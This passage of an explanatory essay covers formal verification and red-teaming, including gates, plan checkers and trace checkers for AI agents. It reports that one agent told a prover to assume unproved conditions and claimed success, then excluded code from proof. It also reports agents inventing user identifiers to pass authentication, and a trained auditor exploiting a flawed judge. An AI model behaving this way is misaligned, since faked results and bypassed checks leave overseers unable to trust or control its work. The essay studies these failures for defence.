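AI agents have recently made large proofs much easier to produce. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) includes an seL4 theorem that two reasoning models failed to prove. Both recognised the project but misused one of its standard proof commands. By September, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reported a machine-checked proof, written largely by agents, of an entire small operating system kernel, xv6. Agents can run the proof checker and try again after each error, which probably explains part of the difference.

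The proof for the xv6 kernel has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code. The whole seL4 development comes to about 23 lines for each line of C. The xv6 work took 102 days, including the time to build the framework, and uncovered 11 bugs. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. One result is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of error messages.

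*SafeJIT* (2026) reports a similar project, which took 29 days to verify an engine that translates programs into machine code as they run. The paper estimates that seL4 took about 20 person-years, including about 11 for the proof itself, but notes that person-years and calendar days are different units. The systems and theorems also differ. For example, researchers have proved that seL4 keeps information from leaking between programs, which the xv6 proof does not cover. Even so, the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully.

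Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the overall approach and helped to design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Checking the results also takes a lot of computing power. In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), checking a single proof file could take hours and 20 gigabytes of memory. Reported prices are hard to compare because a subscription can cost far less than paying by volume for the same use of a model, as *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) points out.

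*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) gives the most specific estimate of the human time saved by using agents. Philipp, who works for the German security company secunet, had agents write and verify encryption and communication software, and the prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. He estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than comparable work by hand. He bases this on one module, which took a junior developer about six weeks by hand and about six hours of supervision with agents, and he calls the estimate illustrative. For most modules, the proofs show only that the program has no run-time errors such as overflows, not that it computes the right result. An equivalent proof for benefits software would show that the program never crashes, but the program could still suspend the wrong people's benefits.

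In 2024, Disselkoen and colleagues tested Cedar's Rust code rather than proving it correct, partly because tools for proving such code were too limited. That choice may change as proofs become easier to produce, and it may also become practical to repeat a proof whenever the rules change. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have already moved their entire proof from Rocq to Lean, which would once have been a huge job.

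The proof checker checks every line of such a proof, so people no longer have to, but they still need to read the theorem, the assumptions and the model. When one of Philipp's agents could not prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. He banned this, and the agent later excluded parts of the code from proof instead. Some exclusions are legitimate, so he relies on human review to catch the others. He also found errors that survived a complete proof because the specification was wrong or omitted the relevant requirement. *SafeJIT* reports that having a different agent attack its claim took few resources and was effective, and recommends doing so routinely.

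## Checking rules that constrain an AI agent

Suppose the benefits office gives its side of the repaired procedure to an AI agent. The agent can send notices, suspend and reinstate accounts, and decide appeals, and a policy gate blocks any suspension unless the office has sent a notice. An engineer can prove that the gate does this, much as Amazon's engineers proved properties of Cedar. But she cannot prove that the language model inside the agent will handle cases well, because the model consists of billions of learned numbers rather than written rules, and nobody has a precise specification of good casework to check it against.

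She can instead treat the language model the way she treated the claimant, as a source of steps that may come in any order. If "no suspension without notice" holds even when the agent can propose any action at any time, it holds for every language model, including one that an attacker has taken over. This requires only that every action passes through the gate and that the gate's record of notices is correct.

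This approach works for safety properties but not for liveness. The gate can block a wrongful suspension, but it cannot make the agent decide an appeal. Since the agent may propose anything, including nothing at all, an appeal could wait forever.

### Before, during and after the run

Engineers can check an agent at three moments, and each gives them different information:

| Moment | What there is to check | A fault it can find in the benefit case | Main weakness |
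|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The whole workflow or plan | The plan accepts appeals but has no step that decides them | Some facts emerge only during the run |
| At each proposed action | The action and everything that has happened so far | The agent proposes a suspension with no notice on file | Later steps are unknown |
| After the run | The complete trace | The agent closed the case with an appeal undecided | Any harm has already happened |

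Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 describe checks before the run, 8 describe checks at each action, and 6 describe checks afterwards. The other 9, such as surveys, are not tied to a particular stage.

Checking beforehand is easiest when the agent's workflow is fixed. AgentProof, one of the tools in the review, extracts the workflow from the agent's code as a graph and checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. In a test on 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent broke a policy on human approval. But most agents in real use choose their steps as they go, so they have no such graph.

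### Checking a plan before it runs

One way around this is to make the agent write its whole plan first. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does this to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an e-mail. CaMeL divides the work between two language models. The first writes the plan as a short Python program, without seeing any untrusted material. The second reads that material but has no tools and can only return values, such as an e-mail address. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and applies a policy before each tool call. A hidden instruction can therefore corrupt a value but cannot add a step to the plan.

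CaMeL applies its policies one call at a time, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule that something must happen later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. A program turns the plan's Python code into a transition system, which can take either branch where the code branches and can repeat or leave a loop after any round. Each state also records which tools the plan has already called and whether the values it passes to them come from an untrusted source. The model checker nuXmv, which the Bosch team also used, then checks the transition system against CTL properties. If a property fails, the program describes the counterexample in English and prompts the first language model to repair the plan.

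One test case is an agent that handles security alerts for a company. It must get approval before it cuts a computer off from the network, and it must eventually resolve or escalate every incident ticket it opens. The second rule is a liveness property, which nuXmv can check because the agent's plan, unlike a language model, is a short program whose paths can be followed to the end. The model being checked treats each tool as a black box, so a pass means only that every path calls a function to resolve or escalate the ticket. The call itself could still fail.

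The team wrote seven properties for this agent and, for each one, an unsafe plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven plans. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one, as the team expected, because they had chosen properties that CaMeL cannot express. CaMeLoT also caught four unsafe plans that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, wrote in response to requests to, for example, skip the approval because time was short. The method worked on the cases it was built for, but there were too few tests to give a detection rate.

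A larger test used AgentDojo, a public collection of office, banking and travel tasks for agents. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can read a shared file at that moment. The team then ran both systems on 97 tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Plan succeeded under both systems | 42 |
| Both systems blocked the plan | 17 |
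| Plan succeeded only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| Plan succeeded only under CaMeL | 7 |
| Both systems allowed the plan, but it did not do the task | 22 |

Nikolaou and colleagues stress that the two systems agreed on 59 of the 75 plans in the first four rows. But the test contained no attacks, so it does not measure how many either system would stop. Only 51 of the 97 ordinary tasks succeeded under CaMeLoT, partly because it treats a value as untrusted whenever it cannot determine the value's source in advance. The team had also switched off nearly all plan repair and used a small language model, so normal use would probably give better results.

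A plan can satisfy every security rule and still not do what the user asked, as the last row shows. CaMeLoT can therefore derive further properties from the request. A language model chooses from ten fixed kinds of requirement, and ordinary code translates its choice into CTL. This method identified exactly the required changes in 85 of the 97 tasks.

A property can include the right action and still allow a wrong plan. One user asked the agent to check recent bank transactions and change the password if anything looked suspicious. The property derived from this request was that, after the check, the plan changes the password on some path. CaMeLoT's model leaves out the conditions on branches, so a plan that changed the password only when *nothing* looked suspicious would also pass.

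### Checking each call with a solver

If an agent chooses each step only after seeing the result of the last one, each action has to be checked when the agent proposes it. The tools themselves often provide no protection. In the τ²-bench airline domain, which Yu and colleagues also used to test their rule compiler, a tool carries out any correctly formatted request, even one that the policy forbids. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) points out that an agent can therefore cancel a non-refundable booking without triggering an error message.

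Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, put a solver between the agent and the airline's tools. They wrote the policy as logical constraints on variables such as a customer's membership tier and the time of booking. When the agent proposes a call, a second language model reads the conversation and fills in the variables that the call depends on. The solver, Z3, then looks for values of any remaining variables that would make the call permissible. If no such values exist, the system blocks the call and returns the conflicting constraints to the agent, which can try again up to three times.

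This test is lenient because the solver may choose any value for a variable without one. If "notice sent" had no value in the benefit case, the solver could set it to true and allow the suspension. Winston and colleagues guard against this by listing, for each tool, the variables that must have a value. A language model still infers those values from the conversation, and the solver cannot detect a misreading.

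The team ran the benchmark's 50 airline tasks four times each, with GPT-4.1 playing both the agent and the customer. About half of the agent's changes to bookings and accounts were invalid without the gate, compared with 29 per cent with it. With the gate, the agent made slightly fewer of the correct changes, but it completed slightly more tasks and was more consistent. Its chance of succeeding in all four attempts at a task was 26 per cent lower than its chance of succeeding in a single attempt, compared with 40 per cent lower without the gate.

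The measure appears to count any change the task did not call for as invalid, which may explain some of the remaining 29 per cent. A gate that enforces the refund policy cannot detect that the agent has moved a customer to the wrong day.

Other errors probably came from the constraints, which took four attempts to write. Language models working alone left out essential rules. A commercial tool from Amazon did better, producing about 600 lines that a language model judged to cover about 95 per cent of the policy. But many of its rules were too weak. One allowed customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, but no constraint prohibited cancelling later, so the solver allowed late cancellations.

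The team found some of these gaps by running the benchmark and repairing the rules that had let bad calls through. *Soteria* (2026), a system that verifies an agent's plan and also enforces rules during the run, needed similar repairs. Writing the rules for each of its three benchmarks took a few hours, but its developers later corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. Both sets of published results are therefore for rules that people had already debugged on the test tasks. A benefits office that wrote its rules from the policy alone should expect worse results at first.

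### Turning a recorded run into a solver query

Some violations cannot be detected from any single call, such as the suspension after a certificate expires, when the only letter on file is about an earlier request.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VIGIL*, check rules against everything the agent has done so far. They work with skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that companies publish for agents to use. Their program records each tool call as an event with a name, arguments, an outcome and part of the output. A language model then drafts rules from the skill's written instructions, mostly using six templates such as "never A" and "A only after B". Because the recorded trace is finite, the program can replace the temporal operators with a plain condition for each event. For "A only after B", the condition is:

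if event e is an A, then some event before e is a B

The two halves can share a variable. A rule for the benefit case could be "a suspension over request x only after a letter about request x". Suppose the trace is:

1. The agent sends a letter about request 1.
2. The claimant's documents arrive.
3. The documents expire, which creates request 2.
4. The agent suspends the account over request 2.

The condition for event 4 requires one of the first three events to be a letter about request 2. None of them is, so the condition contradicts the recorded facts. The solver returns the contradiction and a minimal set of conditions that causes it. Here the set contains only the condition for event 4, so the suspension is the step at fault.

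VIGIL can also run this query before a call takes effect, by adding the proposed call to the trace so far. It can then block a call that breaks a prohibition or lacks a required earlier step. If a rule requires something to happen later, such as a decision on an appeal, VIGIL can check it only when the run ends.

Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. Two of them, AgentSpec and Progent, are earlier systems that check each call as the agent proposes it. The third used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to assess the whole trace.

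| System | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

The team selected many of these runs because the skill's instructions contained an enforceable rule that seemed relevant. This selection probably favours a system built to enforce such rules. On two other public benchmarks, most violations were visible in a single call, and VIGIL was barely ahead of the best alternative. Its added complexity seems worthwhile mainly for rules that connect several steps.

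Some of VIGIL's errors occurred because the trace was incomplete. In one run, the agent called a script that created an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file. The policy required a check between those two steps, but the trace didn't record them as separate events because both happened inside the script. Translating instructions into rules also caused errors. One set of instructions restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the language model dropped the word "bulk", and VIGIL raised an alarm when the agent moved a single appointment. Drafting the rules took about 4 of the 4.4 seconds per run, while the solver took 0.27 seconds.

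The team also ran agents 216 times with published skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, replacing outside commands with harmless stand-ins. VIGIL raised 44 alarms, and the team confirmed 34 of them. A Databricks skill, for example, told the agent to stop if a certain program was out of date, but the agent carried on without a successful version check. NVIDIA's instructions lacked a necessary limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting failed jobs to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem. An office could use such findings to improve its instructions as well as its gate. *AgentLTL* (2026) also uses trace checks to train agents.

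### When the facts are uncertain

A gate may need a detector to check whether a file contains personal data, and the detector will sometimes be wrong. The earlier calculation for a detector that misses 2 per cent of forbidden requests made the doubtful assumption that its misses were independent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and calculates the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with the known error rates, however the errors are related.

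In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, combines the result with file B and sends it to another company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if A is sensitive and the tool fails, or if B is sensitive.

| Step | If everything is independent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A is sensitive and the tool fails | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | The smaller of 0.9 and 0.1 = 0.1 |
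| That happens, or B is sensitive | 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272 | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 |

In the worst case, the tool fails only when A is sensitive, and the two kinds of leak never occur together, so the risk of a leak is the sum of their probabilities. A gate that blocks any transfer with a risk of 30 per cent or more would block this one if it used the worst-case risk, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

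The gap is much larger when a leak requires two detectors to miss the same request. Suppose each misses 2 per cent of forbidden requests. If their errors are independent, only 0.04 per cent of forbidden requests get past both, but if they always miss the same requests, 2 per cent do and the second detector adds no protection. An office that does not know how the errors overlap should therefore assume 2 per cent.

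An exact calculation finds the highest risk under any probability distribution over the possible combinations of facts. With n facts there can be 2ⁿ combinations, usually too many to handle while an agent waits. The team's faster method, based on semidefinite programming, uses only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Its constraints allow every set of these probabilities that a real distribution could produce, but also some that no real distribution could, so the calculated risk may be too high but never too low.

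The team tested the method on two collections of recorded agent runs, leaving out runs too complex for the exact calculation. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. With risk limits of 20, 50 and 80 per cent, it blocked every action that the exact calculation would have blocked and very few others. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 per cent of those actions in one collection at the 20 per cent limit.

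These figures measure how closely the fast method matches the exact one, not how many leaks it prevents. The team generated the detectors' error rates at random and did not check whether any data had really leaked. They also assume that attackers cannot affect the error rates, which would be false for a detector that an attacker can defeat by rewording a request. If the agent keeps combining files over a long run, the bound can rise to 100 per cent even if each file is unlikely to be sensitive, and the gate would then block every transfer.

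### Safe actions and finished tasks

A gate can stop most unsafe actions and still leave an agent that completes few tasks correctly and safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which enforcement blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the gate blocked one unsafe route, agents found others. Some got past the authentication check by inventing user identifiers. A gate that looked up the customer's identity itself, instead of accepting what the agent supplied, should be harder to bypass in this way.

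This finding rests on a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication. Other results point the other way. Winston and colleagues' gate slightly increased the share of tasks completed, and *Reason Less, Verify More* reports that fixed checks before each call raised task success significantly. The review itself includes Agent-C, which steers a language model towards a permitted action instead of only refusing a forbidden one. Agent-C raised the share of tasks GPT-5 completed from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent and its compliance with the rules from 83.7 to 100 per cent.

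These studies used different tasks and measures, so they do not refute the finding, but they make it unlikely that gates always hinder agents so much. Part of the difference may come from what happens after a refusal. Winston and colleagues' agent learns which constraints it broke, and Agent-C supplies an alternative. The mix of tasks also matters. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that some τ²-bench tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to act, so an agent that refused everything could succeed only at the first kind. In the telephone company's tasks, only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, and no gate on the agent's tools can ensure that the customer takes them.

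The rest of the evidence in the review is also thin. Dantas and colleagues used the GRADE scheme to rate how certain the evidence was for their main claims. They rated most of the claims "very low", which means that further studies will probably produce quite different figures, and the other two only "moderate". They also judged 12 of the 38 studies to be at high risk of bias, often because the studies were preprints with little testing, and only 6 to be at low risk.

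The review also has gaps. The team searched six databases in May 2026, and one person selected the 38 studies from 71 records. In September, three team members repeated the search and screened the results separately. They mostly agreed with one another, but the new search returned only 37 records, 13 of which were among the original 38. It also found ten suitable studies that the first search should have found. The review's counts are therefore a rough guide to what researchers have tried.

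### Verifying more than the gate

Even a perfect gate guarantees only something about tool calls, such as that no suspension comes before a notice. The office ultimately cares about what happens to claimants. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending verification to the effects that an AI system has on the world. Their approach has three parts:

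- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may instead establish a limit on the probability of failure.

These correspond to the model, the property and the model checker in the benefit case, but the world model has to cover far more. To guarantee that no eligible claimant goes without food because of an error, it would need to include how people respond to official letters, how often post gets lost and how long a household can manage without income. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach. One of its central ideas is a "gatekeeper", a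 system that allows an AI's proposed solution to be used only if it comes with a proof that it is safe.

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such guarantees are out of reach for the threats that matter most. A proof is about symbols, so it protects people only as far as the world model is accurate. Proving that a new molecule is harmless, for example, would require a complete account of how the human body works and detailed measurements of the bodies concerned, and nobody has either. In a 2024 talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic argued that relying on verification alone would not make AI safe.

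Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. Examples from software support this well. CaMeLoT can model check CaMeL's plans because CaMeL restricts them to a small part of Python, whereas nobody could check an arbitrary Python program this way. Cedar's designers likewise kept their language simple enough to translate into logic.

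His reply is less convincing when the harm depends on biology or on people's behaviour, which engineers cannot redesign. Good design can still reduce how much the world model has to cover. For example, the benefits office could keep paying until an official confirms that the claimant received the letter. Its guarantee would then depend on the official instead of the post.

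## Red-teaming rules that have passed proof and model checking

The rules themselves are a good target for a red team before verification, but afterwards it should attack whatever the proof takes for granted. If the benefits office keeps paying until an official confirms that the claimant has received her letter, engineers can prove that no suspension comes before the confirmation. The proof covers every attempt to cause an unconfirmed suspension, so a red team has little reason to try. It would learn more by giving an official 200 open cases and watching whether he confirms letters without checking.

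### Five assumptions to attack

Most of what a proof takes for granted falls under five headings:

| Assumption | How it fails | An attack on the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right | The property holds, but the law or the claimant needs something else | Suspend a claimant whose letter went to an old address |
| The model includes every outside event that matters | Something happens that no step in the model represents | Have a claimant move house just before the office writes to her |
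| The inputs are true | A variable does not match the facts | Upload a blank page and see whether the office records the documents as received |
| Unverified components do their part | Software, hardware or a contractor outside the proof behaves differently | Stop the printer and see whether the system still records the letter as sent |
| People act as the model says | Staff take shortcuts or misread a screen | Give a caseworker a backlog and see whether she marks letters as sent in bulk |

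Suppose a claimant moves and tells the city's housing department, which doesn't inform the benefits office. The office writes to her old flat, the notice variable becomes "sent", and rule 2 suspends her account. The property "suspended → notice sent" holds throughout, as proved, but she first learns of the suspension when her money doesn't arrive.

Which assumption failed depends on the law. If the office only has to write to the last address it knows, the requirement was right and the address was out of date. If the claimant must receive the letter, the requirement was wrong. The red team therefore needs someone who knows the law. It makes sense to start with the requirement, because the team cannot judge its other findings until that is settled.

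### Sixteen bugs around three proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. These systems keep copies of data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program correctly. The team read the code, ran it on deliberately unreliable networks and disks, and spent more than eight months searching for errors in the protocols. They found 16 bugs, none of which were in the protocols.

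| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to clients, networks and disks | 11 | A client could put a line break in a request and make the server run a second command |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a photo-sharing program could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | If the prover crashed, the tool reported that the program had passed |

Chapar's proof assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated update could overwrite a newer one. The developers replied that their consistency guarantee holds if the network has the communication properties they had stated. They were right about the theorem, but their own program used a network that didn't have those properties.

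Verdi had similar problems with disks and memory. Its recovery code deleted the old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi also crashed in code that a tool had generated from the proved program. That code was logically correct, but it ran out of memory when one computer was more than 500,000 requests behind the others.

Nine of the eleven bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang. Proving that a server keeps responding was not a goal of Verdi or Chapar, so these failures broke no proved property.

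The developers of IronFleet disputed one of the specification bugs. Their specification did not require each request to take effect exactly once. The program filtered out repeated requests, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the filter by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. The developers said that the property, as they understood it, did not include this requirement. Users generally expect it, though, and a payment system verified without it could pay someone twice.

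None of the 16 bugs shows that a proved theorem was false. The team also sampled one year of bug reports from four unverified systems and counted 12 protocol bugs. They warn against comparing total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. Three research prototypes are also a small sample. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the three prototypes is good evidence that proof worked where it applied.

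The connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines, so they are a manageable target. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. However, they designed the tests after finding the bugs, so this figure does not show how many new bugs the tests would catch. In the benefits office, the corresponding parts are the code that looks up addresses, accepts uploads and passes letters to the printer.

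### Random programs against a proved compiler

A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's behaviour. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers on random C programs written by a tool called Csmith. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested mistranslated some valid programs without reporting an error.

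CompCert had six such bugs in its front end, the part that prepares C source code for the proved stages. In one, the compiler mishandled a comparison with a negative number, so a function returned 0 instead of 1. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. A separate program that does the last step of the translation caught the oversized numbers, so these two bugs produced an error message instead of a faulty program.

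The theorem was true in all eight cases. In the first six, an unverified component gave the proved stages the wrong program to translate. In the other two, the model of the processor allowed instructions that the real processor does not have.

In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no wrong translations in CompCert's middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. In GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, 49 of the 79 bugs the team reported were in its middle stages. As with Amazon's tests of Cedar, random testing was most useful on the parts the proof didn't cover. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front-end number conversions that had gone wrong.

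### A helicopter under attack

In a programme called HACMS, DARPA, the US defence research agency, had a red team attack aircraft before and after engineers rebuilt the aircraft's software with formal methods. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher explains that researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that only its own engineers could work on. Professional penetration testers assessed both vehicles at the start and, according to DARPA, were able to take control.

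The quadcopter went through proof, model checking and red-teaming. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the verified kernel seL4, reports on its project page *SMACCM* that model checking established properties of the code of the quadcopter's flight operating system in 2014. In 2015 the group added a computer running seL4, which keeps programs on the same machine apart. On that computer they put an untrusted copy of Linux for the red team to attack.

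*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the best-known test, from February 2017. The Unmanned Little Bird took off from a Boeing site in Arizona and flew a routine mission on its own. In flight, malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked its mission computer. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

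This test exposed no false property or assumption. But the attackers started inside parts that the designers already treated as untrusted, so it mainly tested the isolation that the seL4 proof covers. It is weaker evidence about attackers who get in another way. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a kind of attack that threatens drones protected by the HACMS approach alone, and discusses security flaws in MAVLink, a protocol for communicating with drones. Isolation between programs does not help if a drone correctly carries out a harmful command it should have rejected.

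The quadcopter also appeared at DEF CON, a large hacking conference, in August 2021. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, wrote on the project's mailing list that the verified protection "defeated the hackers comprehensively". He did not report how many people tried to hack it, for how long or with what access, so the claim is hard to assess.

### A Wi-Fi proof that left out a step

In 2017, nearly all protected Wi-Fi networks used the WPA2 standard. When a phone joins such a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on an encryption key. Researchers had published a proof in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and lets each side confirm the other's identity. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that attackers could still read some of the traffic.

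The phone starts using the key after the third message, and it numbers every packet it encrypts. It must never use a number twice with the same key, because an eavesdropper can then compare the two packets and may work out what they contain. If the router does not receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. Many devices reacted by installing the same key again and restarting the numbering. An attacker within radio range could cause this by blocking the fourth message.

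Both proved properties still held, because the attack does not reveal the key the two sides agreed on. The proof's model included key agreement but not key installation, and no property required a device to install each key only once. Manufacturers fixed the flaw by making devices refuse to reinstall a key already in use.

Chapar's servers and the Wi-Fi devices both wrongly treated a repeated message as a new one, so a red team should try sending everything twice. In the benefit case, it could resubmit an appeal after the office has decided it, or deliver an old upload after a newer one.

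### An automated customer that looks for broken rules

Testing rules for AI agents requires a different kind of attack, because an agent may break a rule only after several harmless-looking messages. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play a customer and lead an agent into breaking its policies. The agent books flights on a simulated airline and has eight tools, four that look up information and four that hold, book, cancel or change a flight. It must follow 20 policies, such as quoting prices only in US dollars, never revealing internal fare codes and getting the customer's explicit confirmation before booking.

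The researchers treat the audit as a game between the agent and a simulated customer, which they call the auditor. In each turn, the auditor writes a message, and the agent replies and may use its tools. The auditor sees only the reply. A separate program reads the full record, including the hidden tool calls, and gives the auditor points for every policy the agent has broken, with more points for more serious violations. The first violation of a policy in a conversation counts in full, the second counts half, and later ones count nothing, which encourages the auditor to look for new failures. The auditor also earns points for getting the agent to use its tools or to break policies it has rarely broken before, and loses points for messages that no real customer would write.

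The auditor was a small model with 4 billion parameters, and the agent had 30 billion. The team trained only the auditor, so any improvement came from better attacks. They then ran 50 new conversations for each method and counted how many of the 20 policies the agent broke at least once:

| Who tested the agent | Policies broken (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Fixed script | 1 |
| Untrained auditor, 30 billion parameters | 7 |
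| The same auditor with a few worked examples | 9 |
| Trained auditor, 4 billion parameters | 11 |
| Fixed script written with an expert's key to what triggers each policy | 11 |
| Cooperative customer, 30 billion parameters | 12 |

Training clearly helped, since a much smaller trained model found more than the untrained one. In one conversation, the auditor asked for a flight without giving a departure city. The agent asked for the missing city, but it had also called the search tool without one. Its policies forbid that call, which was not visible in the conversation itself.

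The cooperative customer only tried to complete its bookings, yet it exposed failures in one more policy than the trained auditor did, a rule on disclosing fare conditions when booking. Mishra and colleagues treat a difference of one policy as a tie, so the cooperative customer was about as good at exposing failures as the auditor. A red team should probably include some people who simply try to use the service.

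The trained auditor struggled to get the agent to do anything consequential. More than 90 per cent of the agent's tool calls were searches. Even in the best runs, the agent made at most three bookings and no cancellations, so the auditor barely tested most policies on bookings and cancellations. The auditor did less well when the team used a different language model as the agent, exposing violations of 8 of the 20 policies. It also did less well in a separate test on τ-bench with ten policies written by the team, where training raised the number of broken policies only from two to three.

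The scoring was also unreliable. During training, a language model helped to judge violations of four of the policies. Two of the researchers later labelled 208 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with only 39.6 per cent of them. One version of the auditor had learned to exploit these errors. The number of confirmation-policy violations credited to it rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check confirmed none of them. The table uses fixed checks for all 20 policies, which lowered the trained auditor's score from 12 to 11.

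This agent had no policy gate. Ordinary code could have blocked some of its violations, such as a search without a departure city. With a gate in place, an auditor like this one would be most useful for testing policies the gate cannot enforce, such as mentioning a better fare, and the facts the gate relies on.

### From a finding to a new property

The red team first has to decide whether a failure is the system's fault. Enişer (2025), in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, counts a bad outcome as a bug only if better decisions could have avoided it. For example, traffic can make a crash unavoidable even for a perfect driver. By the same test, the rules are not at fault if a letter burns in a van, but they may be at fault if a suspension follows, because the office could have waited for confirmation.

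The kind of assumption that failed determines the correction:

| What failed | What changes |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Add or rewrite a property |
| Missing outside event | Add a step to the model |
| False input | Use separate variables for the fact and the record of it |
| Unverified component | Extend the proof to it, test it, or allow for its failure in the model |
| Human operator | Allow the mistake as a step in the model, or add a second check |

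Suppose the office decides that claimants must actually receive the letter. The modeller adds a variable for delivery and an outside step that may deliver the letter after the office sends it. The new property is "always (suspended → letter delivered)". The model checker finds a two-step counterexample in which the office sends the letter and then suspends the account before delivery. If rule 2 also requires delivery, the model has 11 reachable states (leaving out certificates that expire), and the property holds in all of them. With this change, the office keeps paying if the post fails to deliver the letter.

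A program cannot test whether a letter has arrived, only whether there is a record of its arrival, such as a signature or an official's confirmation. If the red team has shown that officials confirm letters they have not checked, the model needs a step in which the record changes to "delivered" although the letter has not arrived. The property then fails again. The office can add a second check, or it can accept the weaker property that no suspension comes before a recorded confirmation and measure how often the records are wrong.

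As with the earlier properties, the modeller should put the fault back (here, the old rule 2) and confirm that the check fails. Fonseca and colleagues automated this idea with a tool that makes random changes to a program and looks for harmful ones that still pass verification. To find changes that disabled IronFleet's filter for repeated requests, the tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, so someone has to direct it to the right part of the program.

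The newsletter essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* compares verification to a ratchet because engineers who add a missed property and keep the old proofs up to date never lose a guarantee they already had. Its example is encryption software proven to always produce correct output. Attackers learned to deduce the secret key from how long the software took to run. Engineers could then require every run to take the same time and prove that too, and the original guarantee would still hold.

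The comparison works well for new properties but less well for corrected assumptions. A new outside step adds traces to the model, and an old property may fail on one of them. For example, "every suspended claimant can get her account back" holds in the repaired model, but it fails if the modeller adds a step in which a claimant permanently loses access to her online account and the office accepts documents only through that account. The old guarantee applied only to the model without that step. After any such correction, the office has to recheck every property, including those that seem unrelated.

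### What a clean result supports

Sometimes a test finds nothing. If the trials are random and independent, and each has the same probability p of failure, the probability that n trials in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

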